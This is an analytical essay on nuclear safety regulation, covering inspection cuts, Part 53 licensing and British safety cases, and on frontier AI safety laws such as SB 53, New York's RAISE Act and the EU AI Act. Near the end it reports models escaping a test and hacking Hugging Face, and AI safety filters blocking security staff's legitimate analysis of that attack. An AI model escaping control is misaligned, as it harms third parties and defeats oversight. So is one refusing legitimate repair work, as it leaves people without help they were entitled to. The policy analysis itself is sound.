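GAO's main criticism in 2006 was that the process was poor at detecting a deteriorating safety culture before it caused problems. GAO used "safety culture" to mean habits such as paying attention to detail, following procedures and correcting faults effectively. These habits had been weak at Davis-Besse, and no indicator measured them.

The original design did include three "cross-cutting" areas that affect all seven cornerstones: human performance, how well a company finds and fixes its own problems, and whether workers feel free to raise safety concerns. On 1 July 2006 the NRC strengthened this part of the process by revising its inspection procedures and setting out how to decide whether a plant with known performance problems needed a safety culture assessment.

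The industry objected that these matters were the company's business and that judging them would make oversight subjective again. The objection has some force, because the NRC had created the process largely to get away from subjective grades. GAO still thought the evidence favoured safety culture reviews, though it was not yet clear whether the NRC could do them well.

A bigger weakness is that the rule sends assessors only to plants with recognised performance problems. Davis-Besse had none before the discovery, so the rule would not have sent them there. At a plant like that, the NRC depends on inspectors noticing a common cause behind several small findings.

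In June 2011 the NRC issued a policy statement on safety culture that applies to everyone it regulates, including users of radioactive materials. It defines safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and individuals commit themselves to "emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists nine traits, including a questioning attitude, personal accountability and an environment in which people can raise concerns. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had wanted much the same in 1979. The statement sets out expectations and is not a regulation, so the NRC cannot penalise a company just for lacking one of the traits. That is probably sensible, because a legal duty to have a questioning attitude would be hard to enforce except by checking for documents and training courses, which a company could produce without changing its attitude.

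### Fewer inspections from 2025

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to find ways to improve its inspection programmes, and an executive order of May 2025 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. From 1 July 2025 inspectors checked the minimum number of items in each procedure instead of an average number. In February 2026 the staff proposed much larger changes, and on 25 March the commissioners approved most of them, with amendments (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The NRC puts the combined reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38%.

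That cuts inspection at a typical two-reactor site from 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250. The staff compared the existing figure with the 2,165 hours in 2000 and concluded that inspection had hardly decreased while performance had improved greatly. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls this somewhat misleading, because hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The new level is almost 50% below that peak.

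Some of the changes merge overlapping procedures, but others reduce checks that bear directly on past failures. Flood protection loses its separate inspection, which is merged into two other procedures, and inspectors will spend less time reviewing corrosion by boric acid, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse. The staff also proposed replacing the existing engineering inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with a single 175-hour inspection each year. Crowell approved that proposal and considered an annual engineering inspection essential. The commission's final decision requires the inspection only once every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, 79% less than the existing inspections.

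Oversight of security is changing too. The commissioners approved an overhaul that would cut yearly inspection hours from 287 to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Nuclear News also reported that by 2028 plant owners will lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while the NRC observes.

The NRC justifies the cuts by arguing that plants perform much better than they did in 2000. This is a good argument if the improvement came from better equipment and management that will last without inspectors, but if inspections helped produce it, cutting them could reverse some of it. The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate how many inspection hours were needed. They looked especially hard at procedures that had produced few findings, but inspectors may find few problems either because a check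 is useless or because companies take care when they expect to be checked.

The NRC will also record fewer of the problems it finds. The staff raised the threshold for a "more than minor" issue, so some faults that used to appear in public inspection reports will now appear only in the company's system for tracking corrections. The company must still fix them. But the NRC uses green findings to spot patterns, and Crowell noted that nobody yet knew what share of them would disappear. The staff had also proposed to abolish the team inspection of how well a company finds and corrects problems. Dissenting staff warned that the two changes together could let problems grow unnoticed, and the commissioners kept the inspection once every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope.

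Future counts of findings will therefore be hard to interpret, as counts of security findings already are. Inspectors made 64 security findings in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024, and the NRC attributed part of the fall to its shift towards different kinds of inspection.

The commissioners ordered a review of the cumulative effects, targeted for December 2028, and said they could restore inspections if safety declined significantly. Only a large decline would show up by then. Suppose the country averages eight serious near misses a year and the cuts raise this to ten. The two-year total would rise from about 16 to 20, but chance alone often moves such a total by four in either direction.

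Crowell also recalled a less familiar lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to operating ones. He thought this could happen again as new designs arrive.

### Whether plants became safer

Most official reviews of the process have judged how well the NRC runs it, so they do not establish that accidents became less likely. GAO called it logical, well structured and rigorous. McGaffigan reported that reviews by the Inspector General and others had been generally favourable, and that the White House budget office had scored its management at 89%.

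No American power reactor has suffered a core melt since 1979, but core melts are too rare for that to prove that plants became safer. Evidence of improvement has to come from more frequent events.

The industry's main evidence for the 1990s is a 2001 paper on the safety benefits of risk assessment by EPRI, the industry research body. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, requested the paper and sent it to the NRC. Markley (2001) passed it on to the agency's advisory committee in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*. The NRC's staff compiled figures for the period since 2000 to support their 2026 proposal.

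| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated core damage frequency, accidents starting inside the plant | 1992 to 2000 | Down by nearly two-thirds |
| Unplanned shutdowns per reactor | 1992 to 2000 | Down by more than three-quarters |
| "Significant events" per reactor | 1992 to 2000 | Down by about nine-tenths |
| Accident precursors | 2000 to 2024 | Down by about 60% |
| Unplanned shutdowns | First five years of the process, compared with the years since 2020 | Down by about half |
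| Findings worse than green | 2000–2014 compared with 2015–2024 | Down by about 70% |

Precursors are the most useful of these measures. They are real events or equipment failures that the NRC estimates brought a plant measurably closer to core damage, and the NRC has kept its criteria fairly stable since 2000. Unplanned shutdowns are less informative about severe accidents, but they are easy to count and hard to dispute. They have risen slightly in the most recent years.

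The fall in estimated core damage frequency is weaker evidence. EPRI attributed it to plant improvements and to "better understanding of risk contributors", but the second can lower an estimate without making a plant safer. The estimate excludes fires, earthquakes and most floods. The fall in findings worse than green is also partly artificial, because the NRC changed some of its security thresholds.

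All six measures moved in the same direction, and the falls in precursors and shutdowns are hard to explain by changes in how events were recorded. American plants almost certainly have fewer of the mishaps that can lead to accidents. It is reasonable to infer that severe accidents have also become less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

### What caused the improvement

EPRI's paper credited risk assessment, and Markley noted that it "appears to promote the notion" of a direct link between risk information and better performance. The paper's own chart suggests a narrower conclusion, because core damage estimates fell fastest just after 1992, when companies had finished examining their plants for weaknesses and were fixing what they had found. One of the two largest reductions came from dealing with floods worse than the plant's design rules assumed, which could have disabled both sets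 of a plant's safety equipment. The NRC did not publish its guide to risk-informed licence changes until 1998 or introduce the Reactor Oversight Process until 2000.

Unplanned shutdowns follow a similar pattern. They fell by about 16% a year between 1992 and 2000 but only by 3 or 4% a year under the new process, so most of the improvement came before it. Progress was likely to slow in any case, since companies tend to solve the easiest problems first, so the slowdown does not show that the process was useless. Among the new rules, the Maintenance Rule of 1991 fits the timing best. The NRC's staff list better maintenance among the causes of improved performance, along with plant modifications and extra backup equipment.

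Blanco, Caro and Corbett (2019), in *Managing Safety-Related Disruptions*, tested the effect of the plant examinations more carefully. Using more than 25,000 event reports from 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998, they compared each reactor's record before and after its owner submitted a risk assessment, allowing for a general trend over time. The number of events per month fell by 8% to 27%, depending on the model and the group of plants. The rate of recurring events fell by 42%, so companies seem to have learned to stop the same equipment from failing again.

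UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?*, a summary of the study, reports a typical 12% fall in events and says that fewer recurring events accounted for most of it, but its own figures imply that they accounted for only about a quarter. Recurring events went from 4.5% of the total to 1.8%, so if a plant went from 100 events to 88, its recurring events would have gone from 4.5 to about 1.6.

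The study is good evidence that something changed when companies analysed their own plants. However, owners did not submit their assessments at random times, and other reforms of the early 1990s could have had effects at about the same time. With those limits, the study supports requiring companies to look for their own weaknesses, which Coglianese and Lazer would call a management-based rule. The data end in 1998, just as the NRC began to allow changes to plants' requirements based on risk estimates, so the study does not test what happened when the NRC relaxed or reworded requirements afterwards.

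New ownership is another possible cause. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. Some people feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, which removes any trend common to both groups. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors were generating more electricity. Hausman suggests that the owners became more careful because an idle plant now cost them profits. She considers the estimates noisy and stresses that the incentive works only if a strong regulator can shut down an unsafe plant.

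*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The evidence still counts against the fear that competition would make plants less safe, but it no longer gives much support to the claim that competition made them safer. Other industries offer some indirect support for that claim. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites a study of Indian states that transferred their coal plants to independent, though still state-owned, companies. Forced outages fell by 25%, which nuclear regulation cannot explain because these were coal plants.

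Hausman's comparison also helps separate the effects of ownership from those of regulation. Both groups of reactors were under the same NRC rules, so new rules cannot easily explain a difference between them. Half of the fleet was never sold, so improvement at those reactors must have some cause other than new owners.

Peer review by INPO, the industry's own inspection body, began much earlier. Wolak and Taylor give it part of the credit for the industry's success in managing risk, citing its thorough monitoring and strong incentives. This is plausible, but every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison. The effect of experience is equally hard to isolate. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell had already found reductions in the risk of unplanned outages after Three Mile Island in *Learning by Accident?* (1996). Benson also describes rising reliability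 since the 1970s at reactors around the world, in countries that did not share the NRC's rules.

Closing bad plants can explain only a little of the fall in precursors. Thirteen reactors have shut since 2000, and the NRC's staff found essentially the same trends when they counted events per operating reactor. Counting this way would not remove the effect of the closures if the closed reactors had been much worse than the rest. But even if each had produced three times as many precursors as the average reactor that stayed open, closing them would have lowered the rate per reactor by only about 20%, a third of the fall the NRC recorded.

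Some evidence counts against lighter regulation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events, after controlling for many other differences. Longer reviews may have caught more faults, or the plants may have differed in ways that the controls missed.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the change from prescriptive to risk-informed and performance-based rules. The NRC extended the Reactor Oversight Process to every plant soon after the 1999 pilot, which left little time to compare plants under the new and old systems. Section 50.69 offers a better opportunity because utilities have adopted it one by one over more than a decade. A researcher could compare failure rates for equipment that utilities moved to lighter treatment with rates for similar equipment at plants that had not yet adopted the rule.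 The comparison would be imperfect because utilities choose whether to adopt the rule, but it would address the question much more directly than fleet-wide trends can.

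## Licensing new reactors by outcome

Owners of existing plants could use risk estimates to relax particular rules, but companies with new kinds of reactor had a more basic problem because the NRC had written most of its rules for water-cooled reactors. In a molten salt reactor, for example, it may be impossible to define "core damage" meaningfully. A designer could use the old rules only by asking for exemptions from those that did not fit.

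In 2019 Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write a licensing framework suitable for any reactor technology. The NRC approved it on 25 March 2026 as Part 53 of its regulations, and it took effect on 29 April. NRC (2026) announced it as the first major update to reactor licensing standards since Part 50 in 1956.

### Who may use Part 53

Part 53 is optional, and applicants can still choose Part 50 or Part 52, a licensing process that dates from 1989. Part 53 is open to any commercial fission plant, including conventional water-cooled ones, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

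Congress had asked for a framework for "advanced" reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC no longer required a design to improve on existing ones. In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the NRC answered that "advanced" had proved hard to define and that Part 53's standards were sufficient for any reactor. The NRC considers the old and new frameworks equivalent, but if one is easier for a particular design, applicants will probably choose it.

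### The results a plant must achieve

For design-basis accidents, *Part 53* (eCFR, 2026) limits the radiation dose a person could receive. An applicant must show that someone at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem in any two-hour period after a release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone over the entire time the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

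A dose of 25 rem is at least 250 times what anyone at the boundary of Three Mile Island would have received in 1979. Some commenters wanted 5 or 10 rem instead, and one pointed out that international bodies recommend 2 to 10 rem for the public in an emergency. The NRC kept 25 rem, which matches its other regulations, and explained that the figure is a design tool, not an acceptable dose.

For all other accidents, the applicant must state the plant's overall risk. The final wording in the eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives acceptable to the NRC. One such metric would be a neighbour's yearly chance of dying because of the plant. Industry groups asked the NRC to move this requirement from the draft into non-binding guidance, but the NRC refused because that would "remove a foundational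 element of the regulatory framework".

The rule does not say how low the risk must be. The NRC will accept the health objectives from its 1986 safety goals, but applicants may propose other measures. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought this requirement too vague to ensure that new reactors would be as safe as existing ones. Another commenter thought it unrealistic to expect a company to develop a new risk metric within one application, when the NRC had needed years to develop its own.

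*Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports the new framework, predicts that most applicants will fall back on established benchmarks. The health objectives would then become the standard in practice, though the rule does not include them. The NRC published its draft guide to acceptable metrics, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), only in August, almost four months after the rule took effect.

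One commenter also objected to the phrase "risk performance objective", because performance can be measured while risk is calculated. The NRC replied that its policy has long allowed calculated outcomes. The objection still identifies a limit of licensing by outcome, because before a plant exists, its overall risk can only be estimated with a model. Once the plant is running, the operator does not have to show continuously that it meets the objective, as the law firm K&L Gates noted in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The operator must update the risk analysis at least every five years, and inspectors can check whether the equipment is as reliable as the analysis assumed.

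### From a list of accidents to classes of equipment

An applicant under Part 53 begins by working out what could go wrong with its own design. In a hypothetical helium-cooled reactor, for example, the blower that circulates the gas stops about once in five years. A damper should then open to let outside air carry away the heat, but it sticks shut once in 1,000 demands. If it sticks, operators can start a water system, which fails once in 100 demands.

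The applicant sorts these accident sequences by frequency. Part 53 names three categories but lets applicants set the boundaries between them. The industry method on which the NRC largely based the rule puts those boundaries at frequencies of once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years.

| What happens after the blower stops | Frequency per year | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The damper opens | 0.2 × 0.999 ≈ 0.2 | Anticipated |
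| The damper sticks, but the water system works | 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0002 | Unlikely |
| The damper sticks and the water system fails | 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000002 | Very unlikely |

The applicant then sets criteria for an acceptable result in each category and shows that the plant meets them. It also adds up the risk. If the last sequence gave an average neighbour a 1% chance of dying, it would add a yearly risk of 1 in 50 million, which is 4% of the NRC's health objective for prompt death of about 1 in 2 million.

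Part 53 still requires an analysis of design-basis accidents. The applicant must choose events that could exceed the 25-rem limit if nothing stopped them. According to the eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, the applicant must analyse these events deterministically and cautiously, relying only on safety-related equipment and on human actions that the rule covers.

The applicant has some choice about which equipment that is. If it chooses the air cooling, it must show that the damper and air ducts alone can keep the dose below the limit after the blower stops. The water system would then probably fall into a middle class, "non-safety-related but safety-significant", because the worst sequence would be 100 times as frequent without it. Safety-related equipment must meet the NRC's full quality assurance requirements, while equipment in the middle class gets whatever special measures its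 role requires. Everything else can be ordinary commercial equipment.

This would probably have put the relief valve at Three Mile Island in at least the middle class. But the same analysis now informs the choice of accidents, the classes of equipment and the estimate of overall risk. If the applicant overlooks a way for the reactor to fail, as the NRC's analysts overlooked corrosion at Davis-Besse, all three could be wrong. Under the older approach, a risk estimate could serve as a separate check on a fixed list of accidents. Part 53 partly makes up for the loss of that check by requiring applicants to use other engineering methods alongside the risk analysis and to provide defence in depth.

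### Whether the analysis has to be a PRA

The NRC's draft required every applicant to do a PRA. The final rule also accepts "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The Breakthrough Institute welcomed the change because some new technologies lack the operating history that a full PRA needs.

One alternative is to analyse the worst credible accident. If a reactor contains so little radioactive material that this accident would do little harm off the site, nobody needs to estimate exactly how often it would happen. An industry commenter told the NRC that several designers of very small reactors expect no credible accident to expose anyone off the site to more than 100 rem, which an NRC study used as the threshold for early death.

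This approach is sensible when physics limits the harm, but riskier when the limit depends on a judgment that some accidents are not credible, which is the kind of judgment F. R. Farmer criticised in the 1960s. A lack of operating data makes a PRA less reliable, but switching to another method does not supply the missing data.

### The single-failure rule and its replacement

The clearest difference from Part 50 is that the new framework omits the single-failure rule, which requires a safety system to keep working after any one of its components fails. *Part 53*, the NRC's summary of the framework, explains that the agency dropped the rule because it does not account for how much a component matters to risk.

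In the example, the air cooling would not pass the old test because it has only one damper, even though that damper sticks just once in 1,000 demands. A system with two dampers that each stuck once in 10 demands would pass. If their failures were unrelated, both dampers would stick at the same time once in 100 demands, so this system would fail ten times as often as the one with a single damper.

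That is a strong argument against counting components, but it depends on knowing how often the damper sticks. Confirming a rate as low as 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure. The old rule protected people against bad estimates as well as broken parts. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 20. The worst sequence would then happen once in 10,000 years instead of once in 500,000. A second damper that also sticks once in 20 demands would reduce that to about once in 200,000 years, if the failures were unrelated.

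Part 53 keeps some of that protection for the plant as a whole. For accidents other than design-basis ones, the applicant may not rely only on a single design feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust". The reactor in the example could therefore keep its single damper, but it would also need the water system or some other independent safeguard.

The Breakthrough Institute regards this limit as a remnant of the old approach that can make designs with strong inherent safety more complex without changing their risk much. That may be true of the calculated risk, but an additional safeguard is most valuable when the calculation is wrong, which is more likely for a design with no operating record.

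Part 50 specifies how many licensed operators a plant must have, while under Part 53 the applicant submits a staffing plan based on its own analysis. Part 53 does not set a measurable result for staffing, so the staffing requirement is closer to what Coglianese and Lazer call a management-based rule.

### What stays prescriptive

Part 53 omits the general design criteria, the separate assessment of an aircraft crash and the list of particular engineering codes for inspecting and testing equipment. Several fixed requirements remain:

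- **Quality assurance:** safety-related equipment must meet the same detailed criteria as under Part 50.
- **Fire:** the plant must have detection and suppression systems, and must use fire-resistant materials wherever practical.
- **Chain reaction and cooling:** operators must be able to stop the chain reaction and keep it stopped, and to cool the fuel and stored waste for a long time.
- **Earthquakes:** the plant must have instruments that let its staff assess promptly how an earthquake affected important equipment.
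- **Stored fuel:** the plant must have approved monitors for an accidental chain reaction. Alternatively, the company can fit radiation monitors and show that each fission in stored fuel would cause fewer than 0.95 further fissions on average, with 95% confidence.

Most of these deal with hazards that engineers understand well and that many designs share. An inspector can check for a fire alarm more easily than for a low probability of fire damage, so keeping some prescriptive rules makes sense. But one commenter told the NRC that Part 53 was more complex and burdensome than Part 50. The NRC answered that Part 53 added no burden because nobody had to use it.

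### Faster licensing and Executive Order 14300

The NRC promotes Part 53 as a way to make licensing "faster, simpler, and more cost-effective" while giving priority to safety. Applicants should save work by avoiding exemptions, but faster licensing is so far only a prediction. The Breakthrough Institute points out that applicants must now defend their own safety standard as well as show that they meet it. Developers who value predictability may prefer the old rules. Congress has offered to cover the licensing costs of the first applicant to complete the Part 53 process.

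Critics worry more about the wider rewriting of the NRC's regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, argued in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the government was weakening nuclear safety regulation to supply power for AI sooner. That criticism applies to the wider programme rather than to Part 53, which came from the 2019 law. The NRC had published a full draft of Part 53 seven months before the order.

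The order did affect the final text, however. It directed the NRC to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", along with the model behind it, which assumes that even a very small dose adds some risk of cancer. The draft of Part 53 would have required operators to keep the public's doses from routine releases as low as reasonably achievable. According to K&L Gates, the final rule requires only a programme to control and monitor such releases. The NRC justified the change by saying that its general radiation standards, in Part 20, are sufficient. This is only partly reassuring, because the order also directed the NRC to reconsider those standards.

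The NRC was still rewriting its rules in late 2026. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) described it as possibly the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. On 11 September the NRC proposed another broad revision, which Newsroom America reported would cut requirements the agency considers outdated and give existing plants and new applicants more flexibility. A further NRC proposal would set thresholds for deciding which events count as design-basis and which as beyond-design-basis.

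The NRC has finalised other changes. On 22 October it approved a rule that lets applicants use test data and analyses from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and must still meet the NRC's requirements. Eight days later the agency finalised new procedures for contested licensing hearings. Newsroom America reported that the agency aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

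In November the NRC announced that its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supported the change. It should save experts from routine reviews, but somebody has to decide in advance which issues are significant. In 1976 the committee gave advice about unlikely accidents at Three Mile Island's Unit 2, a conventional reactor, and the NRC's staff set it aside as "generic".

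These changes carry different risks. Reusing good test data can save time without lowering any standard. A shorter hearing or a narrower outside review removes a chance to find mistakes in the applicant's analysis. Part 53 relies on that analysis more than the older rules do, so the analysis needs strong independent review. The case for a more flexible rule is weaker if the NRC reduces that review at the same time.

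### Britain's safety cases

To license a reactor, Britain has long required its operator to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator might claim that the reactor can always be cooled after a power failure, explain which equipment ensures this, and support the explanation with calculations and test results. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation examines the case and challenges weak points. The operator remains responsible for the argument and must update it as the plant changes.

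British law also requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 Court of Appeal decision about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An operator that meets a numerical target must therefore still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

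Suppose a second damper would cost £1.5 million and cut the frequency of a £10 billion accident from 2 in a million per year to 0.2 in a million. Over 40 years it would prevent an average of about £720,000 in damage (0.0000018 × 40 × £10 billion). An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the damper, because it costs about twice as much as it saves. A British operator would have to install it unless a cost of twice the benefit counted as grossly disproportionate, and the law sets no fixed ratio. An American applicant under Part 53 could leave it out if the plant met its risk objective and the other requirements without it.

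The British duty encourages operators to keep looking for improvements instead of stopping at the minimum, the habit the Kemeny Commission criticised. But the duty also makes it hard to know how much is enough. An operator who is unsure what the regulator will consider reasonable may produce more analysis or copy whatever the regulator accepted last time. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review for the British government led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that the country's system of nuclear regulation had become too complex and risk-averse, and often put process ahead of outcomes. The government had set up the review to help it build nuclear plants faster, so its complaints about delay are unsurprising. Its finding about process still matters because Britain's law already set goals, which should discourage box-ticking.

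A safety case can also fail by making a dangerous system look acceptable. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years. He found that they had treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the hazards that destroyed the aircraft. He recommended shorter documents and a new name, "risk cases", so that their authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove the system was safe.

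## What AI safety laws require and where compliance could replace safety

Like Britain's nuclear regulator, the first laws for the most capable AI systems require a company to explain in writing how it controls the dangers of what it builds. Developers usually call this document a frontier safety framework. It is a published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Several developers wrote one before any law required it, and California, New York and the European Union have since given these documents legal force in different ways.

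### Three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, which the AI law archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must write, publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds at which they consider a model's abilities dangerous, their precautions, their use of outside assessors, the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of models they use internally.

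The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. The term covers only single incidents in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

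A large developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Late amendments brought it closer to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to disclose an incident and lets a new state office write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

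The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such risk. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

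### What kind of rule each duty is

The table sorts the main duties into the four kinds of rule used for nuclear plants.

| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of rule | What an official could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan for severe risks and follow it | California, New York, EU Code | Management-based | Whether the plan covers the required subjects and whether the company followed it |
| Decide which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them | California, EU Code | Management-based | The company's thresholds and its reasons |
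| Publish the framework and a report on each new model | California | Prescriptive | Whether the documents exist and cover the listed items |
| Report certain incidents by a deadline | All three | Prescriptive | The date and content of the report |
| Give risk staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | California | Prescriptive | Whether the channel exists and whether managers respond |
| Test models for systemic risks | EU | Prescriptive about testing, management-based about most of the method | The tests and their results |
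| Keep cybersecurity "adequate" | EU | Worded as a result, but with no number | The company's defences, against the official's own judgment |
| Make greater efforts where the assessed risk is greater | EU Code | Partly risk-informed | The assessment and the precautions it led to |

The central duty is management-based in all three places, because a company has to write its own plan and follow it. But most of the individual duties are prescriptive and mostly concern documents and deadlines. SB 53 lists four grounds for penalizing a company: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own framework. Only the last directly concerns how a company handles a dangerous model. None of the laws sets a measurable limit on risk.

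SB 53 is also weaker than the best-known management-based rule, the one for American meat and poultry plants. An inspector there can find a processor's plan inadequate, but SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a developer's framework because its thresholds are too high or its precautions too weak. The framework must describe how the developer approaches each of the ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors, but the law does not require the developer to hire any. The EU's AI Office has more power. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk.

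The penalty may also affect what companies promise, because it gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer that commits to six weeks of outside testing and completes only five has broken its framework, while one that promised "appropriate" testing has not. The fine itself should matter little, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company large enough to face it. A lawsuit, which only the attorney general can bring, could matter much more.

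### The signs from 1979

An inspector could also look for the Kemeny Commission's five signs among AI developers and their regulators. AI safety laws are too new for a fair test, and most of the evidence comes from the incidents of 2026.

The first sign was a standard that people met while the result was still bad. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the hack, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers a mistake. A developer could therefore meet its reporting duty while its models broke into another company's systems. This is a gap in the law, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI mistook compliance for safety.

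A smaller detail of the case resembles the operators' examinations more closely. According to The Record, when Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained attack code. The staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves. The filters would have scored well on a test that counted how often they refused attack code, even though they hindered the people repairing the damage.

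SB 53 also has a category like the "safety-related" class. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer need not report it under that heading before then. The law's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that also counts damage to property. The EU's Code, by contrast, lists theft of weights among the serious security breaches that a company must report within five days.

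But there is little sign so far that engineers neglect whatever falls outside the legal category, which was the real harm at Three Mile Island. Anthropic searched for and published incidents that SB 53 probably did not require it to report. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Both companies were under public scrutiny and had a reason to look responsible, but they still did more than the minimum, whereas Metropolitan Edison would not label its valves.

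The sign of a compliance mentality that fits best is a regulator that checks records instead of equipment. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or visit a developer. An incident report must include only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use. It need not include a cause or a remedy. New York copied the list, according to IRMI. This evidence comes from the text of the law, so it establishes what officials may do but not how developers behave as a result.

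California has started to address this. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor's office, mentions two recently signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. It also announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing through training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. If adopted, these recommendations would move California away from letting developers write their own standard.

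SB 53 handles the last sign, warnings that nobody acts on, better than the rules of 1979 did. A large developer must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. A rule like that might have kept Babcock & Wilcox from losing track of the memo between two departments. But the law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer who notices a problem in another team's work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments.

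Warnings also have to reach other companies, as the one from Davis-Besse did not. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the summary has to be anonymised and aggregated. A line such as "Three incidents involved loss of control" would be of little use to an engineer, just as the heading "valve malfunction" was of little use to a reactor operator. The underlying reports are exempt from public records requests. The office may pass them to other parts of government, but the law does not require it to send a developer the details of a competitor's incident.

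### One framework for the law and another for the company

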